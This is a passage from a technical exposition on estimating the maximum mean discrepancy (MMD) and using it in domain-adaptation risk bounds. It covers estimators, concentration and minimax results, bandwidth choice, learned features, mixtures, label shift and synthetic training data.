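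In the pneumonia study, if the labelling software used for the other hospitals disagreed with the human curators on 5% of the Indiana images, the labelling term for the 0–1 loss would be at most 0.05, because switching between the two sets of labels changes any model's loss on at most 5% of the images. Measuring the disagreement requires running the software on Indiana's cases and comparing its labels with the curators', so this term, like λ, needs labels from the target.

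## Estimating the MMD from samples

The bounds so far contain the MMD between two distributions, but in practice we only have a sample from each. Estimating the MMD from these samples introduces an error, and the bound multiplies both the MMD and this error by the norm of the loss function g. As the samples grow, the error shrinks at the same rate in any number of dimensions, provided we have not tuned the kernel to the samples.

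### Three estimators

Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be independent draws from the source inputs and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ independent draws from the target inputs. The simplest estimator replaces each expectation in the formula for the squared MMD with an average over all pairs, including the pairs that match a point with itself:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_b^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j).$$

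The estimate that includes self-pairs, in which a point is compared with itself, is the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two samples, so it is never negative. If source and target are finite sets of examples, as in the active-learning setting of Viering and colleagues, it is the exact squared MMD. For samples from larger populations it is biased upwards, because a point is more similar to itself than to another point drawn from the same population. With two samples of 100 points from N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the self-pairs add 0.0085 to the squared MMD on average. The estimated MMD is then typically about 0.09, although the true value is 0.

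Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_u^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j).$$

This estimate can be negative. When S = T its average is 0, so negative values must offset the positive ones. In an extreme case, the source and target samples are both {0, 2}. The similarity within each sample is $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$, but the average similarity between the samples is 0.57, because two of the four cross pairs match perfectly. The unbiased estimate is therefore 0.27 − 1.14 ≈ −0.86, while the biased estimate is 0.

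The third estimator, for samples of equal size, uses each point only once. It groups the data into consecutive blocks of two source points and two target points, and averages over the blocks:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_l^2=\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big[k(x_{2i-1},x_{2i})+k(y_{2i-1},y_{2i})-k(x_{2i-1},y_{2i})-k(x_{2i},y_{2i-1})\big].$$

The linear-time estimator is also unbiased. The computation time of the other two estimators grows quadratically with the sample size. With 10,000 points in each sample, they need about 200 million kernel evaluations, while the linear-time estimator needs 20,000. It can also process a stream of data without storing it.

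The linear-time estimate has a larger variance than the unbiased quadratic-time one. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the asymptotic formulas of Gretton and colleagues give a variance 2.8 times as large, so the linear-time estimate needs 2.8 times as many points for the same accuracy. It is still a good choice if data are plentiful and computing time is the constraint. When S = T, the quadratic-time estimate has a bigger advantage, because its error shrinks like 1/m, while the error of the linear-time estimate shrinks only like 1/√m.

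### The finite-sample theorem

A valid upper bound on the MMD needs an estimate plus a correction that covers the sampling error with a stated probability. None of the three estimates is an upper bound on its own. Even the biased one, which is too high on average when source and target are equal, can fall below the true value.

For the biased estimate, Gretton and colleagues provide one. If the kernel takes values between 0 and κ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

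$$|\mathrm{MMD}_b-\mathrm{MMD}|\;\le\;2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{n}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa(m+n)}{mn}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\,.$$

With m points on each side, the right-hand side becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m}}\left(2+\sqrt{\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\right).$$

For κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this correction is about 0.25 with 1,000 points in each sample and 0.078 with 10,000. When the samples differ in size, the smaller one mostly determines the correction. For a hospital with 100 target images and 10,000 source images, the correction is 0.49, and unlimited source images would reduce it only to 0.47.

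The proof starts from the empirical mean embeddings $\hat\mu_S$ and $\hat\mu_T$, the averages of the kernel functions over each sample. $\mathrm{MMD}_b$ is the distance between them, so by the triangle inequality it differs from the true MMD by at most

$$\Delta=\big\lVert(\hat\mu_S-\mu_S)-(\hat\mu_T-\mu_T)\big\rVert .$$

Replacing one source point changes one of the m terms in the average $\hat\mu_S$. Each term has norm at most √κ, so Δ changes by at most 2√κ/m. In the same way, replacing a target point changes Δ by at most 2√κ/n. McDiarmid's inequality, also known as the bounded-differences inequality, applies to any function of independent variables that no single variable can change much. Such a function rarely exceeds its expectation by a large amount. Here it gives

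$$\Pr(\Delta-\mathbb{E}\Delta>\varepsilon)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2mn}{2\kappa(m+n)}\right).$$

To bound the expectation of Δ, Gretton and colleagues compare each sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution, which yields the term 2(√(κ/m) + √(κ/n)). The argument requires independent draws. Several radiographs of one patient are not independent, so counting each as a separate point would make this term too small.

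The constants leave room for improvement. Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet (2016), in *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, calculate the expectation directly. The squared distance between $\hat\mu_S$ and $\mu_S$ averages at most κ/m, just as the variance of a sample mean is the variance of one observation divided by m. This halves the first term. Doing the calculation for both samples together, and using the fact that two kernel functions are at most √(2κ) apart when the kernel is never negative, gives

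$$\mathrm{MMD}\;\le\;\mathrm{MMD}_b+\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{m}}\left(1+\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

The correction is now 0.12 at 1,000 points per side and 0.039 at 10,000, about half the original values. This is still far larger than the typical error. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.02 at 1,000 points and 0.006 at 10,000. Most of the gap exists because the theorem has to hold for every pair of distributions.

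The unbiased estimate can also give a valid bound, but usually a looser one. Its theorem limits the error in the squared MMD. For 10,000 points per side, this error is at most 0.069 with 95% confidence, so an estimate of 0 implies only that the MMD is at most √0.069 ≈ 0.26. The biased estimate would typically be about 0.01 in this case, which gives an upper limit of about 0.09 with the original correction. The unbiased estimate gives the tighter bound only when the distributions are far apart. Rounding a negative estimate up to 0 and using it without a correction is never valid.

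The bound multiplies the correction by ‖g‖, so more data is needed than these figures suggest. For squared loss and Λ = 1, this factor is 4, and the original correction of 0.078 adds 0.31 to the bound. Reducing that to below 0.1 takes about 98,000 points per side.

### Why the rate does not depend on the dimension

The proof does not use the number of input dimensions. It depends on the kernel only through its largest value, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel in any dimension.

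In high dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its own distribution can shrink much more slowly than the MMD as the sample grows. If n points are drawn from the uniform distribution on the unit cube in d dimensions, cubes of half-width r centred on them cover at most $n(2r)^d$ of the volume, which is one half when $r=\tfrac12(2n)^{-1/d}$. At least half of the probability mass is then further than r from every sample point, so the Wasserstein distance is at least r/2. In 10 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.093 for 10,000 points and 0.059 for a million. The hundredfold increase in data reduces it by a factor of only 1.6, whereas the correction for the MMD shrinks by a factor of 10.

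The function classes explain the difference. The distance from x to the nearest sample point is a function with slope at most 1, so it belongs to the class that defines the Wasserstein distance. This function is 0 at every sample point and positive almost everywhere else. An RKHS function with a separate dip at each of 10,000 points would need a large norm, so it has little influence on the MMD. Briol, Barp and colleagues (*Statistical Inference for Generative Models with Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, 2019) prefer the MMD to the Wasserstein distance for fitting simulators that need a lot of computation, partly because the MMD's generalisation bounds are much stronger.

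Total variation is even harder to estimate from samples. In a construction by Gretton and colleagues, a million points are drawn from a continuous distribution S, and T is the distribution that picks one of those points at random. The total variation between S and T is 1, the largest possible value. But 1,000 draws from T contain no repeats more than 60% of the time, and then they look exactly like 1,000 draws from S. So no method can estimate total variation from such samples without further assumptions. The MMD between S and T is at most about 0.001, so missing the difference adds little error to an MMD estimate.

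Dimension can still enter a generalisation bound through ‖g‖. Suppose the loss function is a Gaussian bump of height 1, twice as wide as the kernel. Then ‖g‖ is 1.2 in one dimension, 7.9 in ten and about a billion in a hundred. The MMD estimate would be equally accurate in all three cases, but the bound would multiply its error by ‖g‖.

### No estimator has a faster rate

The error of the estimators shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and a simple example suggests why no other method's error can shrink faster. Let S be N(0, 1), and let T be either N(0, 1) or N(0.01, 1). With 10,000 target points, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is often impossible to tell from the data which of the two is the target. The MMD is 0 in one case and 0.0044 in the other. Any estimator is therefore wrong by at least 0.0022 with a probability of at least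 0.31 in one of the two cases. With m target points and a mean shift of 1/√m, the same calculation gives an error proportional to 1/√m.

In 2016, Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Schölkopf, in *Minimax Estimation of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Radial Kernels*, proved a general result of this kind, known as a minimax lower bound. It covers kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs, including the Gaussian. For every estimator there are distributions with smooth densities for which the error is at least

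$$\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{\min(m,n)}}$$

with a probability of at least 1/14. The constant 0.03 is for the Gaussian kernel and does not depend on the dimension. Their simpler theorem, based on pairs of hypotheses as in the example above, has the constant $1/(8\sqrt{d+1})$ and a probability of 1/5. Up to 15 dimensions it is the stronger result, but it weakens as the dimension grows. To remove this dependence, they replaced a single alternative with a random one, in which the mean of one Gaussian moves in an unknown direction.

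Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, extended the rate to unbounded kernels and to general topological spaces, which covers data such as graphs and sequences. Such spaces have no Gaussians, so they take an arbitrary distribution and slightly raise its density in some places while lowering it in others.

The rate is therefore known, but the constants are not. With 10,000 points in each sample, the general lower bound is 0.0003 and the correction in Gretton and colleagues' theorem is 0.078, about 260 times as large. Better analysis may narrow this gap, but halving the worst-case error will always require about four times as much data.

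### Choosing the bandwidth

Changing the bandwidth changes both the MMD and ‖g‖. As in the earlier examples, let S = N(0, 1), T = N(1, 1) and $g(x)=e^{-x^2}$. In the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ < 1, the squared norm of g is $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{1-\sigma^2})$. The last column of the table below adds the sampling correction of 0.078 to the MMD before multiplying by ‖g‖.

| Bandwidth | ‖g‖ | MMD | ‖g‖ · MMD | With correction, 10,000 points per side |
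|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0.42 at 1 | infinite | infinite |

The true change in risk is 0.16, so even the best bandwidth overstates it by a factor of more than two.

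As the bandwidth goes to zero, the MMD goes to zero and ‖g‖ goes to infinity, because building a smooth function out of narrow bumps takes ever larger weights. Their product converges to a finite value, $\sqrt{\int g^2}$ times the square root of the integrated squared difference between the two densities. But the sampling correction does not shrink with the MMD, because the largest value of the kernel is still 1. With finite samples, the bound therefore becomes arbitrarily large as the kernel narrows. In the same limit, if all the points are distinct, the unbiased estimate goes to 0 but the biased one goes to √(1/m + 1/n), because only the self-pairs remain.

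As the bandwidth σ goes to infinity, the MMD approaches the difference between the means divided by σ. But ‖g‖ grows at least in proportion to σ, because a function of norm 1 can change by at most d/σ over a distance d. For many loss functions, g even leaves the RKHS at some finite bandwidth, as it does here at σ = 1.

The median rule, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between points, gives about 1.07 for these two distributions, so the norm of g is infinite and the bound is useless. A bandwidth of 0.71, which the squared-kernel rule gives when the model's kernel has bandwidth 1, makes the bound finite. The median rule cannot offer a guarantee here because it uses only the inputs, not the loss function. Gretton and colleagues, who used it for testing, call it a heuristic compromise between the two extremes. For a different task, using the MMD to fit the mean of a high-dimensional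 Gaussian, Briol and colleagues prove that the median rule keeps the asymptotic variance of the fit independent of the dimension.

Trying several kernels increases the correction only slightly. Replacing δ with δ/J in the theorem covers J candidates fixed in advance. At 10,000 points per side, this raises the correction from 0.078 to 0.089 for 10 kernels and to 0.105 for 1,000. Deciding which kernel is best is difficult, because minimising the MMD favours very narrow or very wide kernels, and minimising the product requires knowing ‖g‖, which depends on the unknown labelling function.

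Strictly, the theorem does not cover a bandwidth computed from the same data, such as the median. Choosing the kernel on one half of the data and estimating the MMD on the other half avoids the problem, but raises the correction to 0.11. In experiments by Gretton and colleagues, computing the median on the test sample gave results indistinguishable from those obtained by computing it on a small separate subset. This is reassuring for a rule with one parameter, but it is little evidence about kernels with thousands of parameters.

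### High dimension and the power of a test

The dimension-free rate concerns the error of the estimate. A test's ability to detect a difference also depends on the size of the MMD, which can shrink as the dimension grows. Tolstikhin and colleagues, in their paper on mean embeddings, describe a 2015 result by Ramdas and colleagues on two Gaussians with different means. The MMD between them falls towards zero exponentially or polynomially with the dimension, even if their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data can distinguish two distributions, stays constant.

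The bandwidth determines which. Two normal distributions in d dimensions with identity covariance, whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate, have a total variation distance of 0.38 for every d. For this pair, the table compares a fixed bandwidth of 1 with a bandwidth of √(2d), which is close to the median rule's value in high dimension.

| Dimension | MMD, bandwidth 1 | MMD, bandwidth √(2d) |
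|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.017 |

With the wider kernel, the squared MMD falls roughly as 0.30/d. The standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when S = T falls more slowly, roughly as 0.86/(m√d), so the sample size a test needs grows roughly as √d. In 100 dimensions with 1,000 points per side, the squared MMD is 0.0030 and this standard deviation is about 0.0001, so a test that uses the actual distribution of the estimate would easily detect the difference. But the worst-case correction is 0.25, more than four times the unsquared MMD, so a generalisation bound that uses it could not distinguish this target from the source.

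The test's power can increase with dimension, as it did in one of Gretton and colleagues' Gaussian experiments. This can happen when the added coordinates also differ between the distributions.

A smaller MMD would tighten a generalisation bound if ‖g‖ stayed the same. But if the risk rises by 0.1 from source to target, the central inequality implies that ‖g‖ is at least 0.1 divided by the MMD. In 100 dimensions, this minimum is 1.8 for the wide kernel and more than 100 billion for the kernel of bandwidth 1, because the second kernel gives a much smaller MMD for the same shift.

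### Kernels and features learned from the same data

Many domain-adaptation methods train a network φ so that the MMD between its source and target outputs is small. This amounts to using the kernel k(φ(x), φ(y)). Because φ is chosen using the sample, the theorem for a fixed kernel no longer applies.

A sufficiently flexible network can make the estimate meaningless. Suppose it maps every input in the two samples to the same point, but sends new source inputs to one point and new target inputs to another far away. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated MMD is 0, while the true MMD is close to √2, the largest value possible. The estimate can also be too high. When S = T, a network trained to maximise the MMD can send the source sample to one point and the target sample to a distant one, so the estimate is near √2 although the true MMD is 0. A large error is unlikely for any single φ fixed in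 advance, but training searches through a huge number of networks and can find one with a large error.

A uniform guarantee limits the error for all the networks in a class at once, so it also holds for the one that training selects. Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Concentration Inequality for Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD)-based Statistics*, proved such a guarantee for models that generate data. In their setting, one network produces synthetic data and another may learn the features for comparing them with real data. For a class of feature maps alone, and m points on each side, their inequality has the form

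$$\max_{\varphi}\big|\mathrm{MMD}_u^2-\mathrm{MMD}^2\big|\;\le\;C\ell\,(G_S+G_T)+4\min\{4\kappa,\ell b\}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is a numerical constant, ℓ measures how steeply the kernel can change, and b is the largest distance between two feature vectors. $G_S$ and $G_T$ are the Gaussian complexities of the class on the source and target samples. They measure how strongly the best network in the class can correlate its outputs with pure random noise, which is the ability that the memorising networks above exploit.

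For a single fixed φ, the inequality reduces to the earlier theorem for the unbiased estimate, apart from a constant factor. Ni and Huo first prove it for finite classes, with a bound that does not depend on the number of networks. They then extend it to infinite classes that finitely many small balls can cover, provided the feature maps share a limit on their slopes. Networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights meet these conditions. The logarithm of the number of balls grows roughly with the number of parameters, which is 5,101 for a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output.

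The guarantee is loose. With κ = 1, 10,000 points per side and features spread over several bandwidths, the last term alone is 0.31. Since this term applies to the squared MMD, an estimate of 0 would only show that the MMD is below 0.55, and accounting for the network's complexity loosens the bound further. Estimating the MMD on fresh data after training avoids this problem, because the network is then fixed and the ordinary correction applies. However, this leaves less data for training, and the guarantee covers only the final network, not how much data training needs to succeed.

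Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, address the amount of data. They study methods that learn one feature map for the source, another for the target and a shared classifier for both. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{source loss}+\alpha\cdot\text{target loss}+\beta\cdot\text{distance between the features},$$

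where the target loss uses the few target examples that have labels, and the distance can use all the inputs. When the distance is the MMD, their theorem bounds the expected target loss by quantities computed from the training data, provided that the samples are large enough. The number of labelled source examples must grow with the logarithm of the covering number of the classifier and source feature map combined. The total numbers of source and target inputs must grow with the logarithms of the covering numbers of the feature maps.

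For deep networks, they find that the sample size sufficient for the guarantee grows quadratically with both width and depth. A network with L layers of width d has roughly Ld² weights, so this sample size grows in proportion to the number of weights as width increases, but faster than the number of weights as depth increases. They obtain the same scaling for adversarial methods, which replace the MMD with a second network trained to distinguish source features from target features. These results are upper limits on the sample size required, so they do not rule out success with much less data.

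The analysis also suggests how to choose α, the weight on the target loss, when target labels are scarce. The error in the target loss shrinks like one over the square root of the number of labelled target examples, so making α proportional to that square root keeps the error's contribution constant. For example, with a quarter as many target labels, α should be half as large.

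## Mixtures of distributions: what the MMD term becomes

Training sets often pool data from several hospitals, websites or generators, and the data a model is used on may contain the same components in different proportions. The MMD between two such mixtures has a simple form because the mean embedding of a mixture, like any average over a mixture, is the weighted average of its components' values.

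### How the MMD depends on the weights

Let the components be $P_1,\dots,P_K$ with embeddings $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$. If the source mixes them with weights $a_i$ and the target with weights $b_i$, then $\mu_S-\mu_T=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\mu_i$, and the squared length of this vector is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=(a-b)^{\top}G\,(a-b),\qquad G_{ij}=\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle .$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is the average similarity between a draw from $P_i$ and an independent draw from $P_j$. The matrix $G$ determines the MMD between any two mixtures of these components.

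With two components, let a and b be the shares of $P_2$ in the source and the target. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathrm{MMD}=|a-b|\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P_1,P_2).$$

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the MMD between N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) is 0.95. The MMD between a 90/10 mixture and a 50/50 mixture of these two distributions is therefore 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38.

The difference in a fixed model's risk between the two mixtures also scales with |a − b|. If the model's risk is 0.1 on N(0, 1) and 0.3 on N(3, 1), moving from a 90/10 mixture to a 50/50 mixture raises the risk by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Both sides of the central inequality shrink by the same factor, so the bound is proportionally as loose for the mixtures as for the pure components.

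With three or more components, the effects of changing the weights can cancel in the MMD. Suppose the source is N(0, 1) and the target draws half its inputs from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1). The MMD is 0 with the kernel k(x, y) = xy, which compares only the means, and 0.78 with the Gaussian kernel.

### A rare group in the target

Suppose the source is N(0, 1), and the target draws 99% of its inputs from N(0, 1) and 1% from N(3, 1). The MMD between N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) is 0.95, so the MMD between source and target is 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0095. The correction for sampling error at 10,000 points per side is 0.078, or 0.039 with the better constants, so the rare group barely changes the upper limit on the MMD. A significance test would usually fail to detect the group too, because the squared MMD is 0.00009 and the unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.00008 when source and target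 are equal.

Someone who knew to check the values above 3 could still detect the group. On average, 63 of the 10,000 target points lie there, compared with 13 or 14 of the 10,000 source points. In the MMD estimate, random fluctuations across the whole distribution hide these extra 50 or so points.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, missing a group with a 1% share can raise the average risk by at most 0.01. But a bound on the average risk does not rule out that the model is wrong about every member of the group. Since losses are never negative, a group with share b has a risk of at most $R_T(h)/b$. For a 1% group, an average risk of 0.05 gives a limit of 5, which is vacuous. To guarantee a risk below 0.5 in this group, the bound on the average would have to be below 0.005, which is far less than the sampling correction alone.

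A guarantee for the group needs its own shift term. Applying the central inequality with the rare group as the target gives

$$R_{\text{group}}(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\lVert g\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(S,\text{group}),$$

and the MMD here is 0.95 instead of 0.0095. If a share a of the source already comes from the group, the MMD falls to (1 − a) × 0.95. A 50/50 source is 0.47 away from both components, which is the smallest value that holds for both at once. With more components, the weights that minimise the largest distance put the source embedding at the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the component embeddings.

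The MMD is unnecessary when there are labelled examples from each group, because the risk under any mixture of the groups is at most the highest group risk. The difficulty is then estimating the risk for the group with the smallest sample. For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.012 with 9,900 held-out examples and about 0.12 with 100.

### Choosing the weights by minimising the MMD

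A bound for mixed data does not have to use the proportions of the training set. For any weights w that are non-negative and sum to 1, the central inequality gives

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;\sum_i w_iR_i(h)+\lVert g\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}\Big(T,\sum_i w_iP_i\Big),$$

where $R_i(h)$ is the risk on component i. This is the MMD counterpart of the Wasserstein bound for weighted source domains in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*. We are free to choose the w that makes the MMD smallest. Let $c_i$ be the average similarity between $P_i$ and T. Up to a constant, the squared MMD is then

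$$w^{\top}G\,w-2\,c^{\top}w ,$$

and minimising it over the permitted weights is a convex quadratic programme. It has one unknown per component, so it is a much smaller problem than reweighting single examples.

For components N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) and target N(1, 1), the weights that minimise the MMD are 0.71 and 0.29. They lower it from 0.42, for N(0, 1) alone, to 0.32. Whether this improves the bound depends on the risks. With risks of 0.05 and 0.30 on the components and ‖g‖ = 1, the weighted risk rises by 0.07 and the shift term falls by 0.10, so the bound improves slightly. If the risk on N(3, 1) is 0.50 instead, the weighted risk rises by 0.13 and the bound gets worse. Choosing the weights to minimise the whole right-hand side would account for both terms, but it requires a value for ‖g‖.

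Choosing the weights from the data adds little sampling error. For any w, the error in the mixture's embedding is a weighted average of the errors in the component embeddings, so it never exceeds the largest of them. A correction that holds simultaneously for every component and the target therefore holds for all possible weights. With two components and 10,000 points in each of the three samples, the correction is 0.060, compared with 0.039 for a fixed pair of distributions.

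If the target really is a mixture of the components, and no component's embedding is a combination of the others, the programme recovers the target weights. For two components, the estimated share of $P_2$ is

$$\hat b=\frac{\langle\hat\mu_T-\hat\mu_1,\;\hat\mu_2-\hat\mu_1\rangle}{\lVert\hat\mu_2-\hat\mu_1\rVert^2}.$$

In the rare-group example, with 10,000 target points and very large samples of both components, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.003. A share of 0.01 is then clearly distinguishable from zero, although the MMD between source and target is not. The estimate uses only the difference along the direction from one known component to the other, so fluctuations in other directions don't affect it.

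### Class proportions under label shift

The components can also be classes. Under label shift, the class proportions differ between source and target, but the inputs within each class have the same distribution. For example, the target hospital may have more pneumonia patients than the source hospital but the same kind of radiographs for each diagnosis. The labelled source data provide a sample from each class, and the unlabelled target data are a mixture of the classes in unknown proportions. The quadratic programme can therefore estimate those proportions without target labels.

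Label shift usually violates covariate shift. Consider a radiograph that is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia. The probability that it shows pneumonia equals the prevalence, which was much higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. The expected loss at this input therefore differs between the hospitals, and the central inequality for input distributions does not apply. But under label shift the risk within each class stays the same, so the target risk is exactly

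$$R_T(h)=\sum_c b_c\,R_{S,c}(h),$$

where $b_c$ is the target share of class c and $R_{S,c}$ is the source risk within that class. The shift term disappears, and only the error in the estimated shares remains. If the risk is 0.3 for patients with pneumonia and 0.1 for the others, an error of 0.01 in the estimated prevalence changes the target risk by 0.002.

In practice the images within each class often change as well. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* separates the two effects for a new domain T and a mixture S of training domains:

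$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\sum_c|b_c-a_c|\,R_{S,c}(h)+L\sum_c b_c\,W_1(S_c,T_c).$$

The middle term covers the change in class proportions from $a_c$ to $b_c$. The last term covers the change within classes, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, $S_c$ and $T_c$ are the distributions of the network's features for class c, and L limits how steeply the loss changes with the features. The triangle inequality gives a similar split for the MMD:

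$$\mathrm{MMD}(S,T)\le\sqrt{(a-b)^{\top}G\,(a-b)}+\sum_c b_c\,\mathrm{MMD}(S_c,T_c).$$

The absolute values in the risk bound make it looser than necessary. Suppose the prevalence falls from 34.2% to 1.2%, as it does from Mount Sinai to the NIH, and the class risks are again 0.3 and 0.1. The middle term is then 0.33 × (0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 0.13, but the risk falls by 0.07 because the harder class has become rarer. Replacing $|b_c-a_c|$ by $b_c-a_c$ would give this change exactly.

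The paper uses an alignment loss to reduce the within-class distance by pulling features towards the centre of the same class in other domains. A theorem states that the within-class term is at most the sum of this loss, a measure of scatter and the diameter of the feature space. But the Wasserstein distance between two sets of features can never exceed the diameter, and the loss and scatter are never negative. The inequality therefore holds for every network, trained or not, and gives no reason to expect that a lower alignment loss means a smaller distance.

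The minimum of the quadratic programme partly checks the label-shift assumption. If the smallest achievable MMD is well above the sampling error, the target is not a mixture of the source classes. Images from the NIH and Mount Sinai would very likely fail this check with a kernel on suitable features, since a network can tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a change in how one class looks can resemble a change in the class proportions.

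### Training on source and target data together

So far the mixtures described the data, and the model was fixed. Now suppose a fraction β of the m labelled training examples comes from the target, and training minimises a weighted error

$$R_\alpha(h)=\alpha R_T(h)+(1-\alpha)R_S(h),$$

estimated from the two parts of the sample. The weight α need not equal β. A hospital with 100 labelled images of its own and 9,900 from elsewhere might give its own images more than 1% of the weight.

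The bound follows from the relation between the source and target risks. For any model h, $R_\alpha(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ differ by $(1-\alpha)\,|R_S(h)-R_T(h)|$, which is at most (1 − α)(MMD + λ) if the relevant loss functions have norm at most 1. Let $\hat h$ be the trained model, let $h_T$ be the best model for the target, and let ε cover the sampling error. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(\hat h)&\le R_\alpha(\hat h)+(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{MMD}+\lambda)\\
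&\le R_\alpha(h_T)+\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{MMD}+\lambda)\\
&\le R_T(h_T)+\varepsilon+2(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{MMD}+\lambda).
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest weighted training error. The factor 2 appears because the argument passes from the target risk to the weighted risk and back.

Redko and colleagues state this result in their survey, once with the Wasserstein distance and once with the MMD. The Wasserstein version has the factor 2(1 − α), but the printed MMD version lacks it. The MMD and λ therefore stay in the printed bound even at α = 1, when training uses no source data. For α below 1/2, the printed bound is smaller than the one that follows from the argument.

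The printed bound can fail if the class of models leaves out the source labelling function. Suppose the source and target have the same input distribution, so the MMD is 0. Every source label is 0, every target label is 0.5, the loss is the absolute error, and the class contains only the constant predictions −0.45 and 0.5. Training on the source alone selects −0.45, because its source risk is 0.45 and that of the other prediction is 0.5, but its target risk is 0.95. The best target risk is 0 and λ is 0.5, so with unlimited data the printed bound is 0.5, which is below the actual target risk of 0.95. The bound with the factor 2(1 − α) is 1, so it holds.

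The leading sampling term in the survey's theorem is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{m}\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\log\frac2\delta}.$$

It is smallest at α = β, when every example counts equally. Raising α above β lowers the shift term but makes the result depend more on the few target examples. The table, which leaves out a smaller sampling term, shows the trade-off for 10,000 examples, 100 of them from the target, with MMD + λ = 0.2, κ = 1 and 95% confidence.

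| Weight α on the target | Sampling term | Shift term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.396 | 0.450 |
| 0.12 | 0.081 | 0.352 | 0.433 |
| 0.50 | 0.273 | 0.200 | 0.473 |
| 1.00 | 0.543 | 0 | 0.543 |

The sum is lowest at α ≈ 0.12, where each target example has about 13 times the weight of a source example. This is only a small improvement over equal weights. If MMD + λ were above about 0.27, the sum would be lowest at α = 1, which means discarding the source data.

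### Mixing real and synthetic data

The same question arises with synthetic training data, where the target is the real distribution and a generator supplies unlimited extra examples from a slightly different one. If a share q of the training data is synthetic, the MMD between the training mixture and the real distribution is q times the MMD between synthetic and real data. The resulting bias in a bound is $qD$, where D is the norm of the loss function times the MMD between synthetic and real data.

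Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, argue that bounds of this type miss the trade-off that people see in practice. They derive the bias for any integral probability metric, so their argument covers the MMD. With N real and M synthetic examples that all count equally, the bound on the target risk contains

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{N+M}}+\frac{M}{N+M}\,D ,$$

where c depends on the class of models and the confidence level. In terms of the real share $u=N/(N+M)$, this is $\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\sqrt u+(1-u)D$. The function √u is concave, so the sum is concave too, and its minimum lies at one end of the range. If D is at least $c/\sqrt N$, the bound is lowest with no synthetic data. Otherwise it is lowest with as much as possible.

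For example, let $c/\sqrt N$ be 0.10 and D be 0.08. The sum is 0.100 with real data only, 0.111 with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, and close to 0.080 with unlimited synthetic data. No moderate amount of synthetic data gives the smallest sum. But in experiments on small natural images (CIFAR-10) and on brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, Shidani and colleagues found a U-shaped curve, in which the validation loss fell and then rose as they added synthetic data. When they made the synthetic images noisier, the U became sharper and the best share of synthetic data fell.

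The pooled bound in the previous section did have its minimum at an intermediate weight, because it allows the weight to differ from the share of the sample and both of its samples are finite. With unlimited synthetic data, its sampling term would also become linear in the weight and the minimum would again move to one end, so the objection is strongest where synthetic data are most plentiful.

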